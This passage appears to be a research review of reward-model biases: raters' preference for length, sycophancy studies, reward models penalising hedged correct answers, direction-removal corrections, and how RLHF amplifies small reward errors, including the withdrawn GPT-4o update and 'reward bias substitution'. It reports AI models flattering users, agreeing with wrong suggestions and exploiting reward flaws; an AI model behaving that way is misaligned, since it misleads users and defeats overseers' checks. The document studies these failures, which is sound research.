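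*RSI Arena* (2026) fitted Arena's style terms to its own votes, which came in two stages. The length coefficient was 0.169 in the first stage (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in the second (0.242 to 0.559). Arena published a value of 0.249 in 2024. Differences of a few hundredths in such a coefficient therefore mean little.

### Truth and agreement with the user

Most of these regressions have no term for whether an answer is true. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) included one in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views.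 They gave each feature a value of −1, 0 or +1 and fitted the weights with a logistic regression.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen. A neural reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. So a weighted sum of 23 readable features predicted these choices almost as well as a large network, though both got more than a quarter of them wrong.

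No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, other things equal. Raters rewarded truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Matching the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but the top feature varied with the details of the analysis. GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so any errors it missed would have lowered the apparent weight on truth.

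Rewarding truth conflicts with rewarding agreement when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and prepared a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. Five crowd workers without internet access chose between each pair. They tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so the experiment tested whether a third party could recognise a convincing falsehood. A user hearing that they are wrong might choose differently.

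### Clinicians' choices

Expert raters should find errors more easily. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions and compared two models' answers. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the rejected ones. When the regression also included formatting, citations and the identity of the model, the coefficient on length was 0.118 and no longer statistically significant.

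Wu and colleagues' sample is too small to support their conclusion that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to perceived quality. The 95% interval for length, −0.073 to 0.322, includes both zero and Arena's 0.238. Bold text had a large positive coefficient (0.631) and lists a negative one (−0.399), perhaps partly because the two usually appear together.

Only 153 of the preferences came with a written reason. About a third of these reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The clinicians didn't necessarily care more about detail, because accuracy gave them no reason to prefer either answer if both were accurate.

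*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is based on much more data, with 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. For 5,168 pairs of answers, the researchers could compare a clinician's choice with that clinician's own scores.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer scored no higher |
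|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |

Clinicians rarely chose an answer that they had marked as less accurate or more harmful. They often chose between answers with equal scores, so something else determined their choice. In 19.8% of the pairs, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

Elhassan and colleagues then predicted the choices from different groups of features, measuring the fit on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A "safety" group of accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, a "surface" group of length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. The two groups overlap a great deal, since adding the safety group to the surface group improves the fit by only 0.143, and adding the surface group to the safety group improves it by 0.180.

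The finding that surface features explain slightly more than safety depends on counting completeness as a surface feature. But a treatment plan that leaves out a drug interaction is worse medical advice. The same clinician also chose between the answers and scored them, and a clinician who already likes an answer may score it higher on everything.

Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but among longer answers the correlation was 0.01. Longer answers also failed on accuracy 49.6% of the time, against 24.1% for shorter ones. The longer answers may have been for harder cases, and different models answered different questions, but the pattern is what we would expect if errors are harder to notice in a long answer.

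### Answers with planted errors

An experiment can control the errors and length of the answers people compare. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some had factual errors and some had language mistakes, and each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked and edited the answers by hand. A group of 377 crowd workers judged all 5,280 pairings, counting both orders, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged 200 of them. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1,000.

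| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd workers rated a longer answer with several major errors above a short correct one, even though the errors were obvious. One answer about stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Experts rated the short correct answer well above the one with major errors, but they too preferred a longer answer with one minor error to a short correct one.

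Among crowd workers, several major errors lowered a 100-word answer's score by 66 points, or 0.38 in log-odds, and halving its length lowered it by 121 points, or 0.70. Among experts, the errors lowered the score by 1.55 in log-odds and halving the length lowered it by 0.77. Both groups penalised short answers about equally, but experts penalised factual errors about four times as heavily. The expert figures are rough because each type of answer appeared in only a few dozen of their comparisons.

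In the Canberra example, A's lead on facts adds 2.4 to the reward difference, which is more than the experts' choices imply here and six times what the crowd workers' choices imply. The comparison is loose because naming the wrong capital ruins the whole answer, while bad advice about coffee ruins only part of an answer. But a developer who trains on the choices of hurried, non-expert raters can expect a much smaller weight on facts than the illustrative one.

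Wu and Aji also asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, so that good presentation wouldn't hide errors. This didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. Rating features separately helps only if the rater can score each one.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

The effects of length in the voting studies are on roughly the same scale, although the studies measure length and adjust for other features differently. The last column shows the chance that an answer beats an otherwise equal one that is one standard deviation shorter.

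| Source | Voters | Coefficient on length | Chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* | Arena visitors | 0.238 | 56% |
| *RSI Arena*, stage 1 | Arena voters | 0.169 | 54% |
| *RSI Arena*, stage 2 | Arena voters | 0.394 | 60% |
| *What Wins a Vote?* | French public | 0.080 | 52% |
| *MedArena* | Clinicians | 0.118 | 53% |

None of these effects is large enough to decide the Canberra question by itself. Length would have to contribute 1.7 in favour of the paragraph to cancel A's lead on the other features, but even if the two answers were three standard deviations apart in length, the highest coefficient in the table would contribute only about 1.2. If the fact contribution were as low as the one implied by Wu and Aji's crowd workers, however, the paragraph would win with no contribution from length.

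*Preference learning in shades of gray* calls the length effect modest. In the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic's full dataset, the chosen replies averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. But the average gap is a poor guide to the weight on length, because it also depends on how much the two replies in each pair differ in length. If every pair differed by 100 characters, a 16-character gap would mean that people picked the longer reply 58% of the time (58 − 42 = 16), a preference for length as strong as Arena's. If every pair differed by 400 characters, the same gap would mean that they picked the longer reply only 52% of the time.

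An effect of length on people's choices, whatever its size, may be a bias toward longer answers, or length may be a rough but reasonable proxy for useful detail.

There is good evidence that longer answers contain more detail. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a stored note that the user prefers short ones. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84. Its coverage of items critical to the user's decision fell from 88% to 70%, and its coverage of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. So the longer answers included more that mattered, but cutting their length by more than 80% removed only about a fifth of the critical items.

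Readers seem to benefit from detail only up to a point. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions after reading a language model's response, and they were more accurate with medium-length responses than with short ones. Long responses brought no comparable benefit. A capped length score fits this pattern better than a constant weight per word. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data, the weight on length also rose with the length of the prompt, perhaps because people want more detail when they have asked for more.

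People reward length even when it doesn't come with accuracy, which is evidence of bias. Wu and Aji's crowd workers preferred long answers full of errors to short correct ones, and the PRISM participants assumed longer answers were more factual without checking them.

Regressions on votes can't settle which reading is right, because the answers differ in more than length and the length coefficient can pick up those other differences. Arena's researchers give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which is both longer and better. Controlling for which model wrote each answer accounts for that model's habits but not for differences between its own answers. If length reflects completeness, a ranking that adjusts for length penalises models for being thorough.

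Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison using later turns of the conversations, where participants rated two answers from the same model. There, an answer one standard deviation longer got 1.84 more points, a third of the 5.56 in the opening turn. Some of the drop may be because the opening-turn figure partly reflected differences in quality between models, although later turns also differ from opening ones in other ways. The remaining 1.84 points are still ambiguous, because the longer of two answers from the same model may also be more complete.

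Overall choices can also reflect qualities that nobody has listed. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers identified the better of two legal documents 67% of the time when they compared them directly, and 54% of the time when they scored each against a detailed rubric. A regression that included every item in such a rubric could still leave out much of what the lawyers noticed, and could wrongly attribute its effect to length.

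Deliberately varying the length of answers shows its effect on raters better than observing existing answers does, but only if the content stays the same. Wu and Aji's 50-word answers had less room for advice than their 100-word ones, so raters may have been right to mark them down. To isolate length, an experimenter would have to pad a correct answer with sentences that add nothing, check that both versions make the same claims, and show them to raters side by side.

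## Do trained reward models still put length or confidence above correctness?

People have a modest preference for longer answers, and a neural reward model trained on their choices can learn it. In an early study, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, then used it to score 4,000 answers from a language model. Longer answers tended to get higher rewards. They may also have been better, so this pattern alone couldn't show that length caused the higher rewards.

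Developers have since tried to remove this preference, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models. The oldest is a 2023 DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project. The other four, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), were near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, the successor to the benchmark NVIDIA used to choose its weights. All five are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the private reward models behind commercial chatbots.

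### Padding a correct answer

The length test uses the three maths answers described in the first section: a correct one, a wrong one of similar length, and the correct one padded to about 477 words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, attempted each school maths problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong attempt. The model then rewrote the correct attempt at two to three times the length without changing the final answer.

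The reward model compares the wrong answer with each correct version, and gets a pair right if it gives the correct answer the higher reward. If the reward depended only on correctness, the two columns below would match.

| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer over the wrong one | Picks the padded correct answer over the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
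| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa does no better than chance when the two answers are about equally long. It scores 83.7% on padded answers, the highest in that column, but it does so by picking the longer answer. If the correct answers in a benchmark were usually the longer ones, DeBERTa would appear to judge maths well.

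The four newer models have the opposite fault and are more likely to reject a correct answer when it is padded. AllenAI's model prefers the wrong answer in 19% of pairs when the correct one is concise, and in 44% when it is padded.

In the weighted sum, these models behave as if length had a negative weight for these answers. A negative weight does the most harm when the model scores the wrong answer only slightly lower for facts. Suppose the weight on facts is 3, the weight on length is −1, and the correct answer is padded and leads by 0.5 on length. The padding lowers its score by 0.5 points, so if the other features tie, it wins only if it leads by more than about 0.17 on facts. A model that reliably detected wrong arithmetic would easily give it that lead, but even the best of the five prefers the wrong answer in 15% of the unpadded pairs.

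A reward model can reasonably penalise padding, since few people want 477 words on a school maths problem. The researchers ask only that padding not make it prefer a wrong answer. Part of the drop may also be justified, because a small model's longer rewrite could contain new mistakes in the working even if the final answer stays the same.

### Why corrections overshoot

The researchers blame the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't compare models trained with and without the curation.

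Length is hard to correct for because it carries some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models rely on several overlapping features, each of which is partly informative in this way. A correction that weakens the link between length and reward can therefore discard useful information along with the bias, as two earlier corrections did in Bu and colleagues' experiment.

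### Removing one direction from the model

*One Bias After Another* also proposes a correction that needs no retraining. An ordinary neural reward model ends in a weighted sum of its internal values, so if h is the list of those values for a given prompt and answer, the reward is

r = v·h

Here v is the list of weights in the final layer, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

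To find how the model represents padding, the researchers record h for many padded answers and for the unpadded versions of the same answers. They average each group, subtract the second average from the first, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives p, the direction in which padding tends to move the model's internal state. For any new answer, they then remove the part of h that lies along p:

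h(new) = h − (p·h) p

Putting this into the formula for the reward gives

r(new) = v·h − (p·h)(v·p)

The subtracted term, like each term in the four-feature sum, is a feature's value multiplied by its weight. The value, p·h, measures how much padding the model detects in the answer, and the weight, v·p, is set by the final layer. Padding raises the reward if v·p is positive and lowers it if v·p is negative. The correction removes the term in either case, so the same method can correct both DeBERTa's preference for length and the newer models' penalty on it.

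On the maths problems, AllenAI's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and the two Skywork-Qwen models gained 8 and 10 percentage points. Skywork-Llama's 2-point gain was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise ones. Accuracy on concise answers hardly changed for the newer models.

The researchers found the direction using only maths answers, then applied it to RewardBench 2, which covers many other topics. The correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and answer length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The five models' average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the five-point margin the researchers had set as acceptable.

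They also tried the correction on best-of-n sampling, which is closer to how developers use reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a maths question. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models changed by 0.2 points or less. The 64 answers all came from one small model answering normally, so few were probably as padded as those in the first test.

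For general instructions, the researchers built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of prompts. An automatic judge that adjusts for length then preferred the corrected version's picks for four of the five reward models. For AllenAI's model, the corrected version's picks won only 46% of comparisons, so removing the link between length and reward can make the chosen answers worse.

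A length correction can also nearly remove the correlation between reward and length across all prompts without reducing it among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a developer chooses between. Huang, Qiu and colleagues had earlier proposed fitting one overall relation between reward and length and subtracting it. In the same tests on general instructions, their method cut the average size of the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.116 with the method and 0.10 without it. For the smaller Skywork-Qwen model, the same-prompt correlation went from 0.088, a mild preference for longer answers, to −0.228, a stronger preference for shorter ones.

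### The penalty on hedging

The same researchers tested confidence by changing only the wording of an answer. One version puts "The answer is" before the answer, and the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets covering school maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

A reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct answer, then the hedged wrong answer, and the direct wrong answer last. Overall, all five models ranked the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. On maths questions, the best-ranked model, Skywork-Llama, preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct one in only 0.7% of cases. The one exception was AllenAI's model on a set of plausible-sounding trivia questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

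More seriously, hedging can make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. The first column of results averages over the four question sets. The other columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses when the correct answer is hedged, before and after the researchers remove the hedging direction the same way they removed the padding direction.

| Reward model | Picks the hedged correct answer over the direct wrong one | Accuracy lost to hedging | Lost after the correction |
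|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 28% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 53% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 52% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 46% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 22.6 percentage points. For Skywork-Llama, one added phrase lowers it from about 73% to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from random choice. In the Australian example, the equivalent mistake is preferring "The answer is Sydney" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra."

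The penalty on hedging has little to do with whether the model can answer the question. When the three Skywork models ranked a wrong answer above the correct one, they still preferred the direct form of the correct answer to its hedged form in 79% to 100% of cases. After the correction, they preferred the direct form in 23% to 61% of cases on these questions, compared with 56% to 74% on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first. The corrected models therefore tended to favour hedging more on the questions they got wrong, where hedging is most useful.

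The effect also carried over to other prompts. The researchers found 257 pairs in RewardBench 2 where the correction changed which answer the model preferred, and had GPT-5.1 rate from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

Removing a direction can also destroy information, because in a model that already uses confidence sensibly, the direction carries information as well as bias. In a second experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked which label earned the highest reward. Ideally, a model would favour "high" on the questions it gets right and "low" on those it gets wrong. Before any correction, the strongest correlation between the favoured label and whether the model was right was 0.35, for Skywork-Llama. Removing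 the confidence directions raised Skywork-Qwen 8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama's from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the component left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged.

### Agreement and familiar writing styles

Removing a single direction did not fix the reward models' tendency to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model could answer correctly on its own, the models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction partly reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion when they were wrong themselves. On maths questions, AllenAI's model accepted such suggestions 96% of the time before the removal and 28% after, and its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

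The likely reason is that a model's internal states look similar whether it is agreeing with a correct user or a mistaken one. For most of the models, a simple classifier trained on those states did little better than chance at telling the two cases apart.

The rewards also varied with which language model an answer resembled. All five reward models gave somewhat higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average absolute correlation over ten language models was only about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward rankings, so resemblance matters much less than hedging.

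### RM-Bench and formatting

The padding test varies only length and uses only maths problems. RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, also covers chat, code and safety, and varies formatting as well as length. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the better and worse answers in each pair both come in three styles: short and plain, long and plain, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the better answer with each style of the worse one gives nine comparisons. In the Easy group the better answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal group the styles match, and in the Hard group the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

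The weighted sum shows why the groups are useful. Suppose the better answer's content is worth 1 point, and each step in style, from plain to long or from long to formatted, is worth s points. The two answers always have the same style in the Normal group. In each of the other groups, their styles differ by one step in two comparisons and by two steps in the third.

| Value of a step (s) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
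|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.6, +1.6, +2.2 | +1, +1, +1 | +0.4, +0.4, −0.2 |
| 1.2 | +2.2, +2.2, +3.4 | +1, +1, +1 | −0.2, −0.2, −1.4 |
| −0.6 | +0.4, +0.4, −0.2 | +1, +1, +1 | +1.6, +1.6, +2.2 |

The figures are reward differences, so a minus sign means the model scores the worse answer higher. A model with a moderate bias toward elaborate style gets one in three Hard comparisons wrong. One with a strong bias gets all of them wrong and every Easy comparison right. A model that penalises elaborate style does worse on Easy than on Hard. Comparing accuracy on the two groups therefore shows the direction of the bias, which the overall score does not.

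Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *SteerRM* that many reward models score close to chance on the Hard group. To check how much of this comes from formatting, they generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They used the pairs to find the internal features in each reward model that respond to Markdown, mostly in its earliest layers, and switched off the ten strongest. Accuracy on the Hard group rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, including AllenAI's model from the padding test, and overall performance held up. So formatting was causing some of the errors.

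The best recent models do much better on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports overall scores of 92.8 for Skywork-Llama, 82.6 for Skywork-Qwen 8B and 75.4 for INF-ORM, an older and much larger model with 70 billion parameters. These overall scores put a lower limit on the Hard scores. If the three groups count equally, a model with an overall score of 92.8 must get at least 78.4% on Hard, because its three scores add up to 278.4 and the other two groups can contribute at most 200. The same calculation guarantees only 47.8% for Skywork-Qwen 8B, so its Hard score could be no better than guessing.

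Skywork-Llama scored 92.8 on RM-Bench but lost 27 points of accuracy when tested on hedging. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, not how confident an answer sounds, so its scores don't measure the effect of hedging. The padding test also differs from RM-Bench because it used much longer rewrites of answers to a single kind of question.

### Style against a user's values

Style can also compete with the values an answer expresses. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that took different sides on a question of values, such as religion or immigration, and then rewrite each answer in 16 styles, one for each combination of long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold. They tested two trained reward models from Skywork and four language models acting as judges.

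When the researchers gave no information about the user, five of the six models leaned towards longer answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly preferred shorter ones. GPT-4.1 Mini showed the clearest preference for confident answers.

The researchers then described a user's values and preferred style, and had the models choose between an answer that fitted only the values and one that fitted only the style. On average, the six models chose the answer with the preferred style about two-thirds of the time, a lead of 32.8 percentage points. The gap was largest for Skywork-Qwen, at 46.6 points. The profile contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, which might have made the relevant value harder to find, but the preference for style remained when the researchers cut the profile to four of each.

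This result is limited evidence about correctness. The user had asked for the style, so rewarding it is not a bias in the way that preferring a padded answer is. Neither answer was factually wrong, and a model that fails to act on a user's values could still detect a false claim. The experiment does suggest that reward models pick up instructions about surface style more easily than instructions about content.

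### Shortcuts in the benchmark

Developers often choose reward models by their RewardBench 2 scores, so it matters whether a model can score well there without judging content. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, such as "more than 300 words", as short pieces of code. They ran each pattern on the benchmark's answers and kept those that separated better answers from worse ones, both in the data used to find them and in held-out data.

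The patterns differ sharply between parts of the benchmark. The odds ratio is the odds that an answer is the better (or worse) one when the pattern is present, divided by the same odds when it is absent.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | Which answers have it more often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Worse | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Worse | 6.1 |
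| Safety | An apology | Better | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Better | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Better | 2.8 |

In the Focus part, a rule that marked down long or bulleted answers would beat guessing. A developer who tuned a length weight on these questions, as NVIDIA tuned its weights on the first RewardBench, would probably get a negative weight. In the Factuality part, the correct answers tend to have more formatting. The researchers found no useful pattern in the part that tests precise instructions.

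Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run any reward models on these patterns, so we can't tell which models use them. A model doesn't always learn a shortcut that exists in the data. In film reviews, the two researchers found 13 words or groups of words that strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but removing them barely changed a classifier's predictions in any of the 13 cases.

### The sign of the length weight

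For the five reward models, the sign of the length effect depends on how the researchers measure it. The first results column below gives the change in accuracy when they pad the correct maths answer. The second gives the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same general instruction, and the third gives that correlation across all the answers in RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Effect of padding (points) | Correlation within a prompt | Correlation across prompts |
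|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.168 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | −11.8 | 0.088 | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | −13.9 | 0.065 | 0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | −25.0 | −0.061 | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | −7.5 | 0.134 | 0.267 |

Only DeBERTa favours length on every measure. The other four models mark down padded answers, but a developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that all five favour long answers, and might add a length penalty to these four. The correlation across prompts is the least informative of the three measures because it also reflects differences between prompts. For example, a request for an essay may get both longer answers and higher rewards than a trivia question.

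The results in the first two columns are compatible. Ordinary answers to a prompt differ moderately in length, and the longer ones may say more, so a mild preference for them is reasonable. The padded answers were nearly three times as long as the originals and added nothing the problem needed. A reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls would fit both results, but no single weight on length can produce that shape. The padding test compares only two lengths of correct answer, so it can't show where the reward would start to fall.

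The sign of the length weight can change which answer the model prefers. Take the two plans for a week in Canberra from the third section, where the scorer misses that one plan covers only three of the seven days. The three-day plan leads by 0.1 on style, and the seven-day plan leads by 0.4 on length. With a length weight of 0.5, the model prefers the seven-day plan with probability 0.52. With a weight of −0.5, it prefers the three-day plan with probability 0.57. For the original question about the capital, changing the weight from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the probability that the model prefers the correct answer, "Canberra.", from 0.79 to 0.89.

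## What happens when a language model is trained on the reward?

If a reward model scores a wrong answer slightly higher than the right one, a policy trained on its scores can end up giving the wrong answer almost every time, because training multiplies its odds.

Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward while charging it for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × drift

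Drift is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of ln(new probability / starting probability). The number β sets the price of drift. Suppose the policy moves a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. It gains r(A) − r(B) for each unit moved, and its drift charge rises by β times the difference between ln(new/starting) for A and ln(new/starting) for B. At the best policy the gain and the charge are equal, which gives

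new odds of A against B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

So training adds the reward difference, divided by β, to the starting log-odds.

When the length weight is 3, "Canberra." (A) gets a reward 0.7 lower than the confident paragraph about Sydney (B), and the reward model predicts that 33% of people would choose "Canberra." If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "Canberra." by e^(−7), or about 0.0009. A policy that initially gave both answers equally often would then give the correct one about 0.09% of the time.

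| β | Share of "Canberra." with length weight 3 (difference −0.7) | Share with the original weights (difference +1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 99.9998% |

At β = 1, a policy that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving each one as often as the reward model predicts people will choose it. Any smaller β exaggerates the preference. This helps when the reward model is right, as the last column shows, but it also means that small changes in the weights can greatly change the policy's answers near the point where the preference flips. For example, raising the length weight from 2.1 to 2.2 barely changes the preference probability, but at β = 0.02 it cuts the policy's share of correct answers from 73% to 5%.

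Starting with a good model offers limited protection. If the model answered "Canberra." 99.9% of the time before training, it would do so about 48% of the time after training with the length weight at 3 and β = 0.1.

The formula describes the best policy under this objective, but training usually stops short of it because developers run a limited number of steps and a network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. So the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

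Best-of-n sampling also amplifies the reward model's preferences, without any training. Suppose a starting model gives the two answers equally often and the reward model prefers the paragraph. The best of eight samples is then "Canberra." only if all eight are "Canberra.", which happens 0.4% of the time.

### The scale of the weights

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer has the higher reward, so it doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, but it does affect training. Halving all the weights in the example, with β still at 0.1, raises the final share of "Canberra." from 0.09% to 2.9%. Doubling them lowers it to less than one in a million. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

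The scale of NVIDIA's tuned weights is arbitrary, so a developer who trains a policy on the weighted total has to choose β to suit that scale. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the policy write several answers to a prompt and makes the better ones more likely. It usually divides the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which largely cancels a change of scale.

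### Longer answers in early training

According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that producing longer answers was a significant factor behind the improvements that reinforcement learning from human feedback appeared to bring. They tried several fixes, such as balancing the preference data and cutting answers short, but none helped consistently.

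People had only a mild preference for longer answers, choosing them in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, according to Singhal and colleagues' count, quoted in *Patterning in Practice*. *Patterning in Practice* also reports that reward models trained on such data developed a much stronger link between length and reward. But even a reward model that copied the human preference exactly would change a policy a lot. A 56% to 63% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24 to 0.53. If two answers differed only in length and the policy was initially equally likely to give either, training with β = 0.1 would lead it to give the longer one 92% to 99.5% of the time.

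### The GPT-4o update

Training can go wrong even if nobody changes the main reward. In a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks seems to have helped weaken the primary reward signal, according to the company.

Small differences in reward can greatly change how often a policy gives each reply, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and β is 0.1. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply, it learns to give the honest one 99.3% of the time. Now the developer adds a signal that scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. The flattering reply now scores 0.1 higher in total, and the honest reply's share falls to 27%, although the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

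Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI relied on for the launch measured sycophancy. The users' approval was also weak evidence, because the new signal had trained the model to get approval from users.

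### A penalty for each token

The most direct way to correct a reward model that likes long answers is to subtract a charge for length:

new reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

This subtracts λ/100 points from the reward for each token. If the paragraph about Sydney is 50 tokens longer than "Canberra.", a λ of 2 lowers its reward by one point relative to the shorter answer. The reward difference goes from −0.7 to +0.3, and at β = 0.1 the policy's share of correct answers rises from 0.09% to 95%. The same penalty would apply to a correct answer that needed the extra 50 tokens.

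Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty of this form in the experiment that made answers shorter but more confident. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and their reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama from the padding and hedging tests. They trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps at β = 0.02, on prompts from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, so they ran the training twelve times. (Skywork's rewards have their own scale, so these values of λ can't be compared with the 2 in the Canberra example.)

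They then measured several things that the penalty did not target. The policy answered 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA and gave a probability that each answer was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. The policy also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
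|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

At λ = 8, the policy's accuracy on trivia questions was 15 percentage points lower than with no penalty (λ = 0). It also stated slightly more confidence, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. All three changes were statistically significant. At λ = 4 they were smaller and at or near the edge of significance. The runs at λ = 0 showed no such damage, so the penalty caused it.

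Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". When exploiting one flaw in a reward model no longer raises the reward, the policy shifts to exploiting another. Their explanation is that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty discourages hedging further because hedges add tokens.

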